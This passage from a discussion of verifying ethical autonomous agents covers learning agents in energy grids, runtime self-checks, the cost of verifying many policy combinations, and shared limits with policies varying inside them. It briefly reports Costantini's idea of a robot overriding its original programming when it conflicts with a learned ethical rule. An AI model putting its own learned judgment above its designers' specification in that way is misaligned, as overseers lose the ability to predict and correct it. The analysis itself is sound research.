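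The agents share energy in a small neighbourhood grid, and their reward represents the ethical considerations they should respect. An agent may have to choose two amounts at once, such as how much energy to use and how much to buy. With 1,001 possible values for each, there are just over a million actions, too many to try them all. The two learning algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, therefore group similar situations and similar actions and learn a score for each pairing. The agents adapted when the researchers changed the reward, and they performed better than agents using standard learning algorithms.

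Other learning agents combine several principles. In the berry-harvesting simulations in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025), societies of these agents were fairer and more sustainable than societies whose agents used a single principle. Different ways of combining the principles may suit different situations. These experiments are evidence for using several principles in a simple simulated world, but they don't guarantee how the agents will behave in another run.

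An engineer could check a learned policy from the outside, as COOL-MC does, but the result applies only until the agent learns something new. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) argues that repeating the check after every learning step can be difficult or even impossible, and that checks before deployment are also insufficient in open systems, where unfamiliar agents come and go. The paper proposes that agents check themselves while they run. The designer specifies which events trigger a check, what condition should hold and over what period, and what the agent should do if it doesn't. For example, a rule could forbid a care robot from offering medicine again within an hour of a refusal, and require it to call a nurse if it does.

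Such checks cover only what the designer thought to specify, and some detect a problem only after it has happened. Costantini also sees them as a way to build a robot that sometimes overrides its original programming when that programming conflicts with an ethical rule the robot has learned. A proof about the original programming would then no longer describe what the robot does.

### What variety costs

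Suppose a care robot works in three contexts (day, night and emergency) and each household chooses one of four policies, making twelve combinations. Checking one property for all twelve would take five minutes if each check took 25 seconds, the maximum for Ethan's mid-air scenario. It would take 36 days if each check took three days, as it did for the NAO robot with three tasks.

Groups are harder to verify. Five robots that can each have any of the four policies give 4⁵ = 1,024 arrangements, or 3,072 across the three contexts. If the robots are otherwise identical, only the number with each policy matters, leaving 56 mixtures, or 168 cases across the contexts. Each check would also take longer because the model contains five robots.

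Verification has to cover changes between combinations as well as the combinations themselves. A robot that starts a rescue under one policy and switches to another halfway might abandon the person, even if both policies are sound. If the robot can move between any two of its twelve combinations, there are 132 switches to check.

When a household edits one of the four policies, the engineer must repeat three of the twelve single-robot checks. For the group of five, 35 of the 56 mixtures include that policy, so 105 of the 168 cases need checking again. A proof about the procedure avoids this repetition. AJPF checked Ethan's selection procedure with arbitrary labels on the plans, and a deductive proof could treat the ranking as arbitrary too. Such a proof would show that the agent follows any policy a household chooses, but not what the agent would do under that policy.

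There is also less to prove about an agent that has to satisfy several different theories. In the runaway train case, two theories favour diverting the train and two do not, and they have no common scale. A checker could still require that the agent never take an option that every theory ranks below some alternative, but both options pass that test. Adding theories can only reduce the number of comparisons on which they all agree, so the property becomes weaker.

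People may also disagree about who should be able to change an agent's policy. Rautenbach and Keet recommend making it difficult to switch between ethical theories, partly so that people cannot change their ethics to suit each situation. They also show that an agent's decision can depend on whom it represents. A smart home that detects domestic abuse might call the police if it acts for the family, but not if it acts for the abusive husband. If he controls the settings, verification would only confirm that the home does what he chose.

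### Shared limits with variation inside them

A compromise is to verify a small set of limits that every agent shares and let policies vary within them. One component removes the options that break a limit, and the household's policy chooses from the rest. The property to prove is:

□(B(r, chosen(a)) → B(r, allowed(a)))

The robot never chooses an option that the limits exclude. To prove this for every policy at once, the checker can replace the policy with an arbitrary choice among the allowed options. If the property holds whichever option is chosen, it holds for all four policies and for any that a household writes or a robot learns later. This reduces the care robot's checks from twelve to three, one for each context. Editing a policy then requires no new check of the limits, though the edit might still make the robot behave badly within them.

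Limits that forbid something fit this design more easily than limits that demand something. Suppose every smart home must evacuate people from a fire. A filter could remove every option except evacuation, but the house that followed double effect would reject evacuation too and do nothing. So the policy must not be able to reject the last remaining option. Engineers also need to prove that the limits always leave at least one option. If a care robot may never block a door and may never let a confused person go out alone, it must be able to do something else, such as going with them.

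Individual limits also do not guarantee a good result for a group. Two robots can each obey a rule to rescue someone and still go to the same person, so the shared set of rules needs one for dividing up tasks.

It is less clear who should set the limits. Dennis lists overriding safety concerns and legal constraints among the properties worth checking in any ethical system, and Dennis and colleagues point out that some of these apply whatever the user prefers. They leave open when society's values should take precedence over an individual's. Nallur suggests developing separate ethics for each domain as an intermediate step, since people expect different things from a car and a care robot. Hospitals and road authorities already write rules for people in their domains, so they could be natural places to start. A limit that holds in every context would also help stop someone from using context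 switching to make an agent behave unethically in selected situations, a danger that Dennis and colleagues acknowledge.

The marijuana case shows how a limit might leave room for disagreement. The smart home could tell the police, tell the parents, speak only to the teenager or do nothing. It chose neither of the last two under any of the four theories, so a shared limit could exclude those and let each family decide between the police and the parents. But this agreement depends on who took part. Dennis and colleagues ask who is left out when designers consult people about an agent's values. Here it is the teenager, who might well have preferred the home to speak only to her.
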